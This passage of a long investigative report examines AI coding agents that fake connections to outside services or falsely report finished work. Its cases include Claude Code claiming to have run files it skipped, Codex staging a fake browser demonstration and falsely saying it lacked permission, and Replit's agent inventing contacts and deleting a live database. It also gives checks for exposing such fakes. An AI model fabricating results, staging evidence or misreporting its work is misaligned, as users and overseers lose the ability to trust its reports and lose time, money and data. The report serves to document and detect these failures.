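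Like Taylor's seventh SQL file, this fake was a false completion report about a system that exists and responds, and it required no invented data. The post-mortem recommends that an agent stop and ask when it doesn't receive something it should expect, such as a job number. A job number would have been good evidence here because the user could have looked it up in the orchestrator.

The user doesn't say how they discovered that the audit wasn't running, or how long they waited for it. Nearly all of this must come from the post-mortem, which isn't neutral. In it, the agent "strongly" recommends that Google refund the user's tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for), right after the user had asked for extra credit in the same thread. The user's complaints probably shaped what the agent wrote. The technical part is more believable, because the steps are specific and the agent's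 mistake is common.

In *Critical "Execution Hallucination" in Gemini API Shell-Tool Integration*, a developer reports that Gemini 1.5, an older model, described sending commands that it never sent. The developer's app independently logged every tool the model used. When the user asked for the calculator, the log showed the command and the Windows calculator opened. With more complex requests, the model described sending a command but the app received none, even though the connection between the model and the computer was working the whole time.

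*Antigravity bug* (2026), a report filed in May, describes the same gap with files instead of jobs. Antigravity displayed proposed changes, the user clicked "Accept all", and the agent reported that it had made the changes and that the tests passed. The user then checked the disk and found none of the new files. A saving fault could explain the missing files, as it might for the Cursor user who lost almost a week's work, but it wouldn't explain how tests could pass for code that wasn't on the disk.

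A plain error message is less ambiguous than an empty reply, but it doesn't always prevent a false report. In *The 3 hardest technical problems I hit building an AI agent*, a developer describes an agent that got a 404 from an API and told its user that it had updated the record. This agent calls APIs on a user's behalf and doesn't write programs, so it falls outside the cases collected here.

### Payments: the handler that only answers

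The reports about payments contain plenty of broken code, but no well-documented case in which an agent built a checkout that always succeeds and presented it as real. The closest cases involve webhooks.

In an ordinary API call, the shop's program sends a request to the payment provider, whereas a webhook is a message the provider sends to the shop when something happens, such as a customer's monthly payment failing. The shop needs a function, called a handler, to receive the message, respond with a code in the 200s, and then do whatever the event requires. After a failed payment, that might mean emailing the customer, or ending their access if later attempts also fail.

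In *I checked 3 SaaS products built with Cursor this week* (2026), posted on the founders' forum Indie Hackers on 14 April, the poster says that all three products had a handler that did none of this. (SaaS, or software as a service, means software that customers use online, usually for a monthly fee.) The handler would have looked roughly like this:

```python
def stripe_webhook(event):
    if event["type"] == "invoice.payment_failed":
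        print("payment failed:", event["id"])    # a line in the log
    return "", 200                               # tells Stripe it arrived
```

Stripe receives the 200 response and marks the message as delivered. The customer who didn't pay keeps full access. A handler that crashed would be easier to notice, because Stripe would resend the message and list the failed deliveries.

The problem is that the code does no work after returning the 200. Returning the 200 first is fine by itself, because Stripe tells developers to send a successful code quickly, before any complex work that might take too long.

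This handler is a stub, but on the available evidence it isn't a fake connection, because the message really comes from Stripe and the program doesn't invent any data. The post doesn't include what the founders asked Cursor for or what the agent told them. If a founder asked for complete subscription billing and the agent said it was finished, that was a false completion report. If the founder only asked for a way to take payments, the agent may have delivered that and left out a part the founder hadn't thought of.

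The post itself warrants caution. The poster describes opening a product's website and reading the page source, but a webhook handler runs on the server and doesn't appear there. The free audits offered in the post use a read-only Stripe key, which wouldn't show the founder's code or who has access in the founder's database. The poster must have learned what was inside the handlers some other way, perhaps from the founders, but doesn't say how. In the comments, they say they are building a product to automate these audits.

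A second post from the following week is more convincing on this point because the founder opened the code himself. In *I checked a founder's Stripe webhook handler live on a call* (2026), the founder of an eight-month-old product says that his app handles failed payments. When asked to find the relevant lines, he reads out that the handler "logs the event and returns 200". He hadn't changed it since launch, so the app had never handled failed payments.

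In the previous 90 days, Stripe had sent the message 31 times, and in 26 cases the subscription showed no corresponding change within 48 hours. The post counts these as 26 users who hadn't paid and still had access. That may be too high, because Stripe sends the message after each failed payment attempt, so one customer with an expired card can produce several. More importantly for this report, it is unclear from the post whether an AI wrote the handler. The same is true of *I found $2,300 leaking silently from a founder's Stripe account*, a similar post about a leak that lasted 11 months.

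Even so, within a week, Garrido's article *The Silent Billing Bug Every AI-Generated SaaS Has* had extended the claim from three products to every AI-generated SaaS product. Garrido sells a weekly report of Stripe data and recommends it in the article.

### Payment failures that people could see

Most of the other complaints about payments describe problems that users noticed without looking for them. The Replit forum thread *Why does Agent struggle with Stripe so much?* is mainly about set-up. One user says the usual difficulty is knowing that products and prices must exist in Stripe before the agent starts the integration.

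Another Replit thread, *Stripe Monthly Subscription Functionality*, describes a real connection that looked broken, nearly the reverse of a fake one. A user had Claude Sonnet 4 review an app that sold premium accounts. According to the review, the payment went through and the webhook updated the database correctly, but the app was still using information it had stored when the customer logged in. Customers who had just paid would have seen the word "FREE" and complained immediately.

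Stripe has published an account of trying to have an agent connect Stripe to Salesforce, a system for managing customer records. The agent used incorrect field names, referred to a field that didn't exist, and left out a setting, which caused an error when the developers tried to deploy the result. They needed five more rounds over a couple of hours to get it working, but the program never showed them a payment that hadn't happened.

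Some integrations run without errors but still produce the wrong result. In Stripe's *Reading the signals*, an adviser who reviews the payment systems of large customers describes code that looks correct, and mostly is, but doesn't do what the business intended. The webhook handlers fit this description better than they fit the definition of a fake. The same is true of a problem in the troubleshooting section of a Replit guide, where a customer's deposit succeeds but the app doesn't confirm the booking. Replit advises asking the agent to connect the payment event to the booking's status in the database, the step that was also missing in the Indie Hackers posts.

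### Email that goes nowhere

A fake email connection needs even less code than a fake payment. The agent can write a `send_email` function that prints "Email sent" and returns `True`. The user clicks a button, sees a confirmation and has no reason to suspect a problem until a customer reports a missing receipt.

Wasp, a framework for building web apps, includes a legitimate version of this same function, an email sender called Dummy that prints each message in the developer's console instead of sending it. According to Wasp's *Sending Emails*, Dummy is only for use during development, and the production version of the app won't build if a developer leaves it in place. Developers can tell from the name that the sender is a mock, and the failed build keeps it from reaching customers. An agent that writes its own version in a few lines provides neither protection unless somebody asks for it.

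The best-documented complaint about email falls just short of faking a connection. It concerns Base44, a website that builds apps from descriptions. In *AI coding agent should warn that Core.SendEmail doesn't support external email addresses*, Grout asked the company to change its agent's behavior. Grout wanted an app that could email people who weren't registered in it, but the agent repeatedly recommended a built-in function, `Core.SendEmail`, without mentioning that it can only send to registered users. Grout spent a "significant number of credits" trying to make it work.

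The email service and the function were both real, but the agent was wrong about what the function could do. It is unclear from the request whether the agent ever said the emails were going out, or whether the function returned an error for outside addresses. If the function returned success but dropped the messages, the app would have behaved as if the connection were fake, even though the agent had written a genuine call. Grout's description of repeated attempts suggests that the failure was visible.

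A similar restriction can mislead a developer who does test the connection. Resend, a service for sending email from programs, provides a test domain for people who haven't yet registered their own. Dreamlit (2026), a company that sells email tools, notes that this domain delivers only to the account holder's own address. If the developer asks the agent for an invitation email and tests it with their own address, the message arrives, but invitations to anyone else don't. As with the order number that doesn't exist, the developer has to change the input, this time to an address that doesn't belong to the account holder.

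### Why are there so few fake checkouts?

One reason may be that agents have less need to invent payments. If an agent has no key for a weather service, it can only stop or make something up. Payment providers, however, offer a sandbox, a separate version of the service for test payments. Replit says its agent connects a Stripe sandbox so that users can test the checkout before going live, and that purchases in mobile apps are simulated during development. Both are disclosed mocks. Stripe's sandbox also fails safely because it refuses real cards. If the owner forgets to switch to the live service, the first real customer can't pay, and the owner will probably hear about it.

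Fake payments are also easier to catch than most fake data because the payment provider keeps its own record. Some of the automated graders in Stripe's benchmark for coding agents look for a matching object in Stripe. Replit's guide tells users to run their own check by paying with a test card that Stripe always declines and making sure the app doesn't confirm the booking. A checkout that always succeeds would fail that test in under a minute. Even without the test, the owner will eventually notice that sales are producing no money.

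Email has a weaker version of the same protection. Nearly everyone who builds an email feature sends the first message to themselves. That test exposes a function that only prints "Email sent", but not the Resend restriction or a fallback that starts hiding failures months later.

People who find fake checkouts may also not write about them. A developer who catches one during testing can replace it the same day and has little to report. A business that shipped goods for a month without charging anyone has a reason to keep quiet. The Indie Hackers posts come from somebody looking for customers with billing problems, and the founder in the second post is anonymous. More cases could easily be in Reddit threads and GitHub issues whose titles mention neither payments nor fakes, so the small number of reports is weak evidence that agents rarely fake checkouts.

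## How were the fakes found, and how long had they lasted?

Only three of the accounts give a figure for how long a fake lasted, and in all three it was less than a week. For most of the others, dates and the order of events allow a rough estimate. In *Why is AI Studio simulating things?*, a post in the table from Google's AI developer forum, Katje describes an app that was meant to have Gemini locate every person in a photo and then cut each one out. AI Studio had replaced the call to Gemini with code that made up the locations.

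| Case | Service | What exposed the fake | Time from claim to discovery | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemkin's app, in Gil | Contact database | Unknown | A week at most | Inferred |
| *Canceling Subscription for Malfeasance* | Database | Unknown | Two days | Stated |
| *Cursor Agent Lies* | Not named | A second AI read the script | Almost a week | Stated |
| Taylor, seventh SQL file | Database | Tool-call log | Minutes | Inferred |
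| Taylor, column count | Database | The database rejected the SQL | About a session | Inferred |
| API sample data, in AI Productivity | Unnamed API | Something downstream broke | Three days | Stated, second-hand |
| *Stop using mock data!* | The user's own API | The owner saw wrong data | Unknown | Neither |
| Katje | Gemini | Wrong cut-outs, then the model's displayed reasoning | Unknown | Neither |
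| *Cursor was supposed to do a curl check*, web page | Website | Probably the command itself | Minutes | Inferred |
| Same thread, login test | Login system | An early changelog entry | Minutes | Inferred |
| *This month the simulation and hallucination has gotten so bad*, surveys | Satellite data | The user asked the agent | Hours | Inferred |
| Same thread, clean-up job | Job orchestrator | Unknown | About a day at most | Inferred |

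The estimate for the clean-up job comes from the date on the agent's post-mortem, which is one day after the Great Lakes progress report. The times in the table probably understate how long fakes last, because nobody can report a fake they haven't found. Two Stripe faults lasted much longer, eight and 11 months, but they aren't in the table because it is unclear whether an AI wrote the code.

### What exposed the fakes

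Developers found the fakes fastest by reading what the agent had run instead of its summary. Taylor had his answer as soon as he opened the tool-call log. Because Claude Code's claim specified "all 7 SQL files", he could check that number against the log and see that one file was missing, which would have been harder if it had only said "the migration is complete".

Raw output can also contain an error that the agent leaves out of its report. In *Your Agent Lied About Running the Code*, Wu Long retells an issue filed against OpenClaw, another AI agent, that didn't involve an outside service. A user asked for a Python script that would read a data file and print basic statistics. The raw output was `python: command not found`, which showed that nothing had run. The agent still reported column names and row counts. It also said it had saved the script, but the file didn't exist.

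Some users noticed something was wrong without a log because they knew what the data should look like. The owner of the domain list saw that the entries were wrong. Katje got the right number of boxes, but the cut-outs showed a piece of sky or something else instead of people. Seeing the wrong output didn't always reveal the cause. Katje's app kept failing until the model's displayed reasoning included a ban on simulating anything, which revealed what the code was doing. Taylor got a database error when Claude Code used the wrong column count, but still needed a session to trace it.

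Both of those fakes went directly to a step where they couldn't pass as real. A database rejects SQL written for the wrong number of columns, and a piece of sky is obviously not a person. The sample data in the API case apparently went through every later step for three days without causing an error, since "paid" is a valid payment status. The more closely fake data match the expected format, the longer it takes for a later step to fail and expose them.

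A downstream failure also led Lemkin to discover the database deletion, but not the invented people. *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) quotes his post, which says he caught the deletion when batch processing (a job that works through many records in one go) failed and he "pushed Replit to explain why". He had complained about fake data the day before, so this failure can't be how he first found it.

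In the Cursor case with the second AI, the fake lasted longest of all those with a stated time because the user worked for almost a week before asking for a second opinion. If the mock data was in the file from the start, asking on the first evening would have exposed it. Apart from waiting for a failure, all of these ways of finding a fake are quick once somebody tries them.

An AI reading the code can still miss fakes that don't have suspicious names, as the audit from the Great Lakes thread suggests. Nearly everything it flagged had a telltale name, such as `mock_llm.py`, `synthetic_grid.rs` or `dummy_a`, or called a random-number function. One of the programs it missed was `render_cedarville_real.rs`. The results look like those of a search for suspicious words, which finds mocks that their authors labelled but misses a function called `get_order_status` that always returns 49.00.

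The same user learned more by asking how much of the progress report was simulated. About five minutes later, judging by the timestamps, the agent answered that about 95% of the reported processing was simulated. It didn't show how it had arrived at that figure.

But the Cursor user had apparently asked about mock data too, and the agent insisted there was none. One difference is that the Great Lakes question assumed some of the work was simulated and asked only how much. An agent may agree with such an assumption whether or not it is true, so its answer is a reason to open the files rather than proof of a fake.

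### Why pages and tests miss a fake

A page that appears on the screen without errors proves only that the program had something to display. Even hundreds of tests can pass without any of them using the connection.

Raph gives a clear example in *828 Tests Passed. The Feature Didn't Work*, although nobody faked anything. Raph manages AI agents that are building SAM, a platform where users submit a programming task and a coding agent carries it out on a rented server. The agents had rebuilt this feature in eight sets of changes, each with its own tests and an automated code review.

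On 28 February, Raph submitted the first real task to the rebuilt system. SAM set up the server, registered a session and marked the task as in progress. The logs contained no errors. About thirty minutes later, Raph opened the workspace and found Claude Code waiting for its first message. The software had called `createAgentSessionOnNode`, whose name suggests that it starts an agent, but the request only added a session to a list. Claude Code would start only when somebody connected through a browser, even though the feature's main purpose was to work unattended.

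All 828 user-interface tests had passed, as had tests of other parts of the system. They checked that the task moved through its steps, that the server registered a session on request, and that the screen displayed progress. None checked whether a task got from the user to the agent. The empty screen revealed the fault within half an hour. If an agent had filled the gap with a sample conversation, the tests would still have passed and the screen would have looked fine.

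A test that replaces the service with a mock can't, by design, detect a missing connection, and agents write many such tests. Hora and Robbes studied 2,168 repositories and found that 23% of agents' commits (saved sets of code changes) changed tests, compared with 13% of other commits. Among the commits that changed tests, 36% of the agents' added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Together, these figures mean that about 8% of all agent commits added a mock to a test, compared with a little over 3% of other commits. A project can therefore quickly collect passing tests, none of which contacts the service.

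The difference between 36% and 26% partly reflects which projects use agents. In repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the typical shares were 27% for agents and 24% for others, a negligible difference by the statistical test used. In repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the difference was small. Some projects also ask for mocks. Home Assistant, a home-automation program, instructs agents to mock external APIs, and agents added mocks in 61 of their 87 test commits there. The study identifies agents' work by the name attached to the commit, so it counts an agent's code as human work if a developer commits it under their own name alone.

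The study also can't detect fake connections. Hora and Robbes identify a mock by looking for words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake" in the names in the code. This works well in test files, and they had correctly identified 94 of the 100 mock commits they checked by hand. But an agent that fakes a connection is unlikely to label it that way, and the fake is in the program itself, which they didn't search.

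### Two checks that proved nothing

A check can query a real database and still be worthless. Taylor reports that Claude Code copied 60,000 rows from one place to another, then ran a query to verify that the source rows existed in the target. He objects that such a query "returns 100% by definition".

He doesn't show the query, and his objection doesn't apply to every query that fits his description. If the copy had lost 500 rows, a well-written check would have reported them missing. But it is easy to write one that can't:

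```sql
SELECT 100.0 * COUNT(target.id) / COUNT(source.id)
FROM source JOIN target ON target.id = source.id;
```

`JOIN` keeps only the rows that are in both tables. A lost row disappears from both counts, so the result is 100 whether all 60,000 rows arrived or only 600. A query that counted correctly but compared only ID numbers would also miss any row whose contents had changed. A better check starts from every source row and compares the contents too:

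```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM source LEFT JOIN target ON target.id = source.id
WHERE target.id IS NULL OR target.price <> source.price;
```

`LEFT JOIN` keeps source rows that have no match. The result should be 0, and every lost row or altered price adds 1. You can test a check like this by deleting a row from a test copy of the target table and seeing whether the result changes.

In the other case, an agent staged the evidence. Luu (2026), in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find the commit that introduced a user interface bug. Codex first named a commit from after the period he specified, then one or two others that were obviously wrong, and finally a plausible one. It told him it had written a test and confirmed the result.

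Luu asked for a video of the full program in the normal browser test environment. Codex replied that it didn't have permission, which Luu says was false, and offered a recording made with Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser from a script.

The video showed the feature working before the commit and failing after it. Luu found it convincing, but something felt wrong, so he tried to reproduce the bug by hand on both versions. He discovered that Codex had faked the demonstration, using an artificial browser environment designed to imitate the bug. Such a setup could make any commit appear to have caused the bug, even a spelling correction. Luu had asked for the right evidence, and the clearest warning was that Codex used a different environment from the one he had specified.

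He still asks agents for recordings. In his experience, requiring one somewhat reduces false bug reports, and having agents independently examine the video and the code behind it reduces them further. For the staged bug, the code would have been the better place to look, because the video looked right.

### Checks that a fake connection fails

A good check requires something the program can't produce without the service. AI Productivity suggests testing for a specific value the developer doesn't control, a record count that should change between calls, or a timestamp from the live system. The last two are weaker evidence than they seem, because a program can generate a changing number at random and read the time from its own clock.

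A specific value is a better test, as long as the agent doesn't know it. The owner of the domain list had pasted real results into the chat as examples, so Gemini could have returned those domains without contacting the API. The shop owner should choose an order never mentioned in the chat and compare the page with the payment provider's dashboard.

The equivalent check for a program that sends data is to look for a record on the provider's side. Stripe's benchmark for coding agents uses this check. Its 11 environments contain code, databases and working test keys. Automated graders operate the finished program through its API or web pages, and some also inspect the objects it created at Stripe.

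In one task, the agent has to replace an old payment form with Stripe's Checkout page, make a test purchase in the browser and submit the ID of the resulting Checkout Session. Stripe issues that ID and can look it up, so an agent that only built a convincing payment page would have nothing valid to submit. One agent failed the task because it accidentally moved the browser's focus away from the form, couldn't enter the card details and gave up, although refreshing the page would have solved the problem. Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, averaged 92% on the four tasks that combined server code with web pages. The agents in this benchmark had valid keys, so the score doesn't show what they would do without one.

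Stripe also found agents that took an error as proof of success. They had been asked to upgrade Stripe's code library without changing what the program did. Some tested the upgrade with data that didn't exist in Stripe, received an HTTP 400 error and considered the task complete. One concluded that the program was working because it returned "a proper Stripe error" for an invalid customer ID.

That reasoning is partly right. If the error came from Stripe, the program had reached Stripe with a valid key, since a missing or invalid key would have produced a 401. A fake connection would probably have returned a customer. But the code that handles a successful reply, which a library upgrade could easily break, never ran. In a better run, the agent wrote scripts to create test data and used it to check the upgrade.

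Developers can also change a value at the source and see whether the change appears in the program. The shop owner could refund a test order in the provider's dashboard and reload the page. If the data were hardcoded, the page would still show "paid" instead of "refunded". The same check works on a database, where it also exposes data held only in the program's memory. Some programs store recent results for a few minutes to avoid repeated requests, so an unchanged page isn't immediate proof of a fake.

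Lemkin's app would have passed this check if the invented people were in the real database. Checking a handful of values can also miss a fake that affects only some requests. Luu favours fuzzing, in which a program generates many varied inputs. For the shop, the program could try valid, nonexistent and badly formatted order numbers, and compare each result with the provider's records. An agent can write the fuzzer, but Luu finds that language models are poor at deciding how to vary the inputs, so the owner would need to specify what to include.

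All of these checks can pass on a program with a silent fallback if the real call happens to be working. To find the fallback, a developer has to make the call fail. The simplest way is to supply a wrong key and require an error. If `get_order_status` read its key from a setting called `PROVIDER_KEY`, the test could look like this:

```python
def test_wrong_key_causes_error(monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.setenv("PROVIDER_KEY", "wrong")
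    with pytest.raises(requests.HTTPError) as error:
        get_order_status("1042")
    assert error.value.response.status_code == 401
```

The first line of the test replaces the key, and the rest checks that the function stops with a 401. With the fallback in place, the function would return "paid, 49.00" without an error, so the test would fail. A function that only returned hardcoded data would also fail, because it never uses the key. An owner who doesn't write code can enter a wrong key in a test copy of the site and restart it. If the page still shows orders or a green "Connected" label, that is a sign the connection is fake.

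A wrong key only tests how a program handles a 401, the code for failed authentication. Katje suspected that the made-up locations were a response to a 429, the code for too many requests. A program could report a 401 properly and still return sample data instead of reporting a 429. It is hard to make a real provider return a 429 on demand, so the practical test is a mock that always returns one.

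## What damage followed, and how did the companies respond?

Most of the reported damage is lost working time, and the person who lost it is usually the only source. Nobody else has confirmed a loss from a fake connection in any of these cases. Replit confirmed one large loss, the deletion of Lemkin's database, but that was a different kind of failure, and he recovered the data.

In the table, "claimed" means the evidence is the user's word, "documented" means the company confirmed the loss, and "possible" means nobody has reported it happening.

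| Kind of loss | Reported examples | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | Almost a week on a Cursor script; a whole session for Taylor | Claimed |
| Fees | $200 a month for Taylor; at least $800 in a week for Lemkin; €300 for a research session with Codex | Claimed, and none is the cost of the fakes alone |
| Discarded code | A calculator; most of a week's script | Claimed |
| Decisions based on false data | None | Possible |
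| Harm to customers | None | Possible |
| Deleted live data | Lemkin's database | Documented, but not caused by a fake, and reversed |

### Time, fees and discarded code

The time a fake goes unnoticed is a poor measure of how much work is lost. In the API case that AI Productivity summarises, sample data passed as real for three days, but the developer may have spent most of that time on other parts of the program, which would still be usable. The Cursor user whose script was full of mock data more plausibly lost a week of work, because they had been working on the script itself.

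Taylor writes that some of his sixteen kinds of false report wasted minutes and others wasted entire sessions. The one that took the most time was what he calls the apology loop, in which the agent admits a bug, describes the right fix, and then either doesn't apply it or applies the same broken version again. He pays $200 a month for Claude Code, but the subscription shouldn't be counted as a loss, since he still uses it every day because he thinks the code it writes is excellent.

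False completion reports also cost money when users pay by usage. In *Urgent*, a refund request on Google's forum, an Antigravity user says three hours on one problem used up all their paid credits. They tried Claude and then Gemini 3.1, and both repeatedly reported that the error was fixed. The user doesn't allege a fake connection, but the cost builds up in the same way, because each false report leads to another paid attempt.

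Lemkin gave the most detailed figures. On Day 7 of his project, he wrote on SaaStr's blog that three and a half days of work had cost $607.70 on top of his $25-a-month plan, and that he had spent more than $200 the day before. He wasn't "even mad about it", because he estimated that a development team would cost $50,000 to $150,000. His spending figures cover everything the agent built, including any parts that worked. At the rate he gives, roughly a dollar a minute, an hour on the fake algorithm would have cost about $60.

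The Cursor user who cancelled their subscription lost less code than their opening post suggests. In a later post in *Canceling Subscription for Malfeasance*, they say the agent wrote the HTML and CSS (the page's content and appearance) "just fine", but the calculator was missing.

In *Claude Code Assassin ==> Cursor Support Hides*, another Cursor user lists missed deadlines for reporting on a national event, wasted tokens and hours of rebuilding. They asked for a refund of several days' tokens and a free year on a more expensive plan. The agent had falsely reported that work was complete, but it had also deleted a polling system for volunteers, and the deletion alone is enough to explain the rebuilding.

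### False results in research

In 2026 a developer said that Codex had hardcoded false results into analysis scripts during a research session that cost 300 euros. It is unclear how much of that money went on the affected scripts or whether the developer used the results. The account is available only in a second-hand summary, so it deserves less weight than the forum threads.

Strictly, this is a fake connection only if the scripts were supposed to get their data from an outside service, but it could do more damage than a fake connection in an app. Suppose a script should compare two groups of patients, but the agent has typed in a difference of 12%. The researcher expects a single number and gets one. No customer will complain about it, and the researcher may put it in a paper or use it to choose the next experiment.

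The Great Lakes user faced a similar risk, because the invented finds had precise coordinates that could have sent a search to the wrong place. The user doesn't report acting on any of them.

None of the accounts describes a customer harmed by a fake connection. In the closest case, a founder's Stripe handler ignored failed payments, and the business, not its customers, lost money.

### What Lemkin lost

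Lemkin got the deleted records back within about two days. The project was only nine days old, though Fortune quotes the agent as saying it had "destroyed months of work in seconds". Much of the data may have been older than the project, since it came from SaaStr's own contacts.

The invented data may have done more lasting damage than the deletion. If the agent was already overwriting real contacts with fake ones by day four, as Gil reports in Gizmodo, any copy Lemkin restored from just before the deletion would have contained the fakes too.

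To remove the invented people, he would have had to restore a copy from before day four, losing any genuine changes made since then, or check the people one by one. If SaaStr still had the original contact list somewhere else, he could have imported it again. The published accounts don't mention a clean-up, so it is unknown whether the invented people were still in the database after the recovery.

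According to SaaStr, the agent also falsely claimed that the deletion could not be rolled back, which "nearly prevented data recovery". Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim instead of relying on it.

### Replit's fixes

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly on 20 July 2025 and called the deletion "unacceptable". According to Tom's Hardware, TechTarget and The Stack, he announced or described several measures:

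- Replit would automatically separate the development database, where the agent works, from the production database with the live data.
- Users could restore a whole project from a backup with one click, and Replit would improve this system.
- The agent would get access to Replit's internal documentation, which it had lacked.
- A planning-only mode would let users discuss a project with the agent without letting it change any code.

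NDTV quotes him promising Lemkin a refund "for the trouble" and a postmortem to determine exactly what happened. The amount of the refund isn't public.

Replit delivered at least two of these measures. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separate databases as already in beta. PulseAugur, which collects company blog posts, lists Replit's launch announcements for both the separate databases and the planning mode. Lemkin called the changes "mega improvements" and, according to SFist, kept using the app.

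Separate development and live databases directly address the deletion. They also limit the damage from invented data, because an agent that can't write to the live database can't overwrite real contacts with fictional ones. But the agent can still fill the development database with made-up people and tell the user the matchmaking works, and the app would look as convincing as before.

Access to documentation addresses the false claim about the rollback, but not the invented people or the fake algorithm. SaaStr's list of five problems also omits these, and its entry for "AI Deception and Hallucination" covers only the rollback claim. Replit's first fixes therefore solved most of the problems SaaStr later listed, but not the ones Lemkin had complained about first. SaaStr's main reservation was that the planning mode still wouldn't enforce a code freeze.

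Replit came closer to addressing fake connections in September. Its *Agent 3 Launch* (2025) announced an agent that tests its own work in a real browser and fixes the faults it finds. The tests cover API calls, database interactions and outside services, according to Replit's documentation.

In *The Three Pillars of Autonomy*, a talk on Replit's behalf, Catasta (2025) said that without testing, agents build "painted doors", such as buttons that do nothing or screens that show mock data instead of data from a database. In Replit's internal evaluations, more than 30% of individual features were broken when the agent first connected them. The figure covers every kind of broken feature, so the share with mock data must be lower.

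Replit originally asked its users to test their apps, but they didn't want to. Now a separate testing agent writes a script that clicks through the app. It can also call the APIs, read the logs and look in the database, and it reports what it finds to the main agent. Catasta said one reason for this was to check the main agent's claims that it had finished, because the result might be "hallucinated".

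This is the only company response among these cases that clearly deals with fake connections. It also effectively confirms that Replit's agent produces them, although not that it did so in Lemkin's app. Catasta doesn't say how many fakes the new tests catch. In *Feedback on Claude's tendency to produce fallback/mock implementations*, posted after the launch, a user complaining about mock code wondered whether Agent 3 had already solved the problem and they were only cleaning up after Agent 2.

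### Cursor's answer

In *Canceling Subscription for Malfeasance*, an apparent Cursor staff member replied that Cursor's models come from other companies, so it "cannot directly control or confirm" what they write, although it works to tune how it uses them. They also said the user had probably not been precise enough. As an example, they described a request for a website that takes a salary and works out a monthly budget, which a model might mistake for a design job. They said Cursor was preparing learning materials on how to write better requests, and that the user could email to ask for a refund.

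This explains why hardcoded values might have been there, but not why the agent said it had built a calculator when it hadn't, which was the user's complaint. A model that had mistaken the request for a design job should have said that it had designed a page. The user also replied that they had given "very clear" instructions. A refund would have returned the fee, but it wouldn't have made the agent's later reports more reliable.

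### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

In June 2026, several reports of invented tool output were still open on Claude Code's issue tracker. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* lists them and mentions no reply from Anthropic. It recommends switching back to the previous model, Opus 4.7, which users say rarely or never invents tool output. One of Taylor's safeguards is a script that checks whether an edit changed the file. He based it on code that a user had offered to Anthropic, which Anthropic hadn't adopted when he wrote his post.

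A report on the tracker can be closed without the problem being solved. A separate AI Productivity article cites an analysis of about 26,000 closed issues. Bots had closed almost half of them, 9,990 as duplicates and 3,092 for inactivity. A duplicate can point to an original that is still open.

Anthropic has responded to complaints about quality in general, and Fortune (2026) notes that the company has publicly denied deliberately making its models worse. In April 2026, Anthropic's engineers traced one fault to a bug in how Claude Code manages the text the model works from. The bug affected only old sessions. It got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and the engineers took more than a week to find it. Their explanation concerns the software around the model and doesn't cover invented data.

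OpenAI's published responses also deal with other problems. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, its investigation of user complaints, reports slight performance problems on some older hardware, which OpenAI removed. It also examines how often Codex summarises a long conversation to make room for more. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Most often, the model tried to change the setting for the user's home folder and deleted the folder by mistake, usually when the user had given it full access without protections.

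As far as is publicly known, Google has not answered the complaints on its forum about the domain list, the simulated surveys or the work that Antigravity reported as done but hadn't done.

### Was the model, the user or the tool to blame?

Members of the Cursor thread argued about who was responsible. Some blamed the model. "Cursor isn't a model. It can't lie to you," one wrote. Cursor provides the editor and the tools, and another company's model wrote the false report. Taylor's research partly supports this view, because he found users of several other coding tools describing the same behavior when those tools ran Claude.

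But the user pointed out that they had paid Cursor. Cursor had also decided which models to offer and how to run them. A company that can tune a model's behavior in its product has some responsibility for that behavior, even if it can't control every sentence the model writes.

Others blamed the user. One member argued that any experienced programmer would have noticed the hardcoded values and checked that the program was using the database as soon as the feature was in place. Another added in *Canceling Subscription for Malfeasance* that accepting bad code makes the problem worse, because the model reads the existing project before each new request, and hardcoded values that the user has accepted then look like what the user wants. The Stack similarly criticised Lemkin's "blithe acceptance" of the agent's claim about the rollback.

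This is good advice for anyone about to release a program to customers, and Lemkin drew much the same lesson. TechTarget quotes him telling other users to accept their "new role as QA engineer", the person who tests software before release. But the advice is less convincing as a reason to blame this user, who noticed the problem within two days, which isn't especially careless. The agent's report would still have been false if the user had read the code sooner.

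It also assumes that the user can read code. That is a fair assumption about many Cursor users, but much less so about Replit users. Catasta compares Replit's users to passengers in the back of a driverless taxi and says he can't trust them to make technical decisions. A company that sells its product to such users can't reasonably blame them for not reading the code.

One member of the thread claimed that Cursor and similar products secretly instruct models to produce placeholder content, but refused to post any evidence. Another asked what Cursor would gain from annoying its customers, and got no convincing answer.

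Taylor makes a much better case. He argues that Claude Code treats the model's description of its work as true, although the program has a log of what the model actually did. It could compare the two before showing the user a message, and warn of any mismatch. The company that runs the tool and keeps the log is better placed to do this than the model's maker or the user.

Such a check would have caught Taylor's missing file but not the fake "paid, 49.00" result, because in that example the agent did write the function and run the test, so the log would match its report. To catch that kind of fake, the tool would have to test the connection itself, as Replit says its agent now does.

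## How far can the reports be believed, and how common is the behaviour?

Nobody outside the dispute has checked most of these accounts. A developer describes what an agent said and what turned out to be wrong, usually without including the prompts, the code or the tool-call log. Many developers were angry when they wrote, and some were asking for a refund. Anger can affect what people leave out, even when what they report is true. The Cursor user who cancelled their subscription, for example, didn't mention in the opening post that the agent's code had partly worked, or that the hardcoding had lasted only two days.

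### What makes an account stronger?

The best evidence for a report is a record that the agent's software made automatically during the work. Taylor used one such record, the tool-call log, to show that Claude Code had skipped one of the seven SQL files. His post doesn't reproduce the log, so readers have to trust him, but as a satisfied daily user he has less of a grudge than most.

File names, line numbers and exact error messages help other people check a report if they can open the files, but most of the projects in the cases collected here are private. An AI can also produce exact details easily. The Great Lakes thread is by far the most detailed account, and almost all the detail comes from an agent that had been inventing shipwreck finds.

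Some users also have an AI help them write the complaint. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes a GitHub report about Claude Sonnet 4.5 that names the file the agent changed against instructions and the error that followed. The report refers to its author as "User", which suggests that an AI drafted at least part of it. Taylor wrote his post with Claude Code's help, and mentions that it tried to summarise a section he hadn't finished. A report written this way may be accurate, but it's hard to tell which details the user saw and which the AI supplied.

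A company's reply is strong evidence for whatever the company actually concedes, which in Replit's case was only the deletion.

| Account | Support beyond the user's word | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
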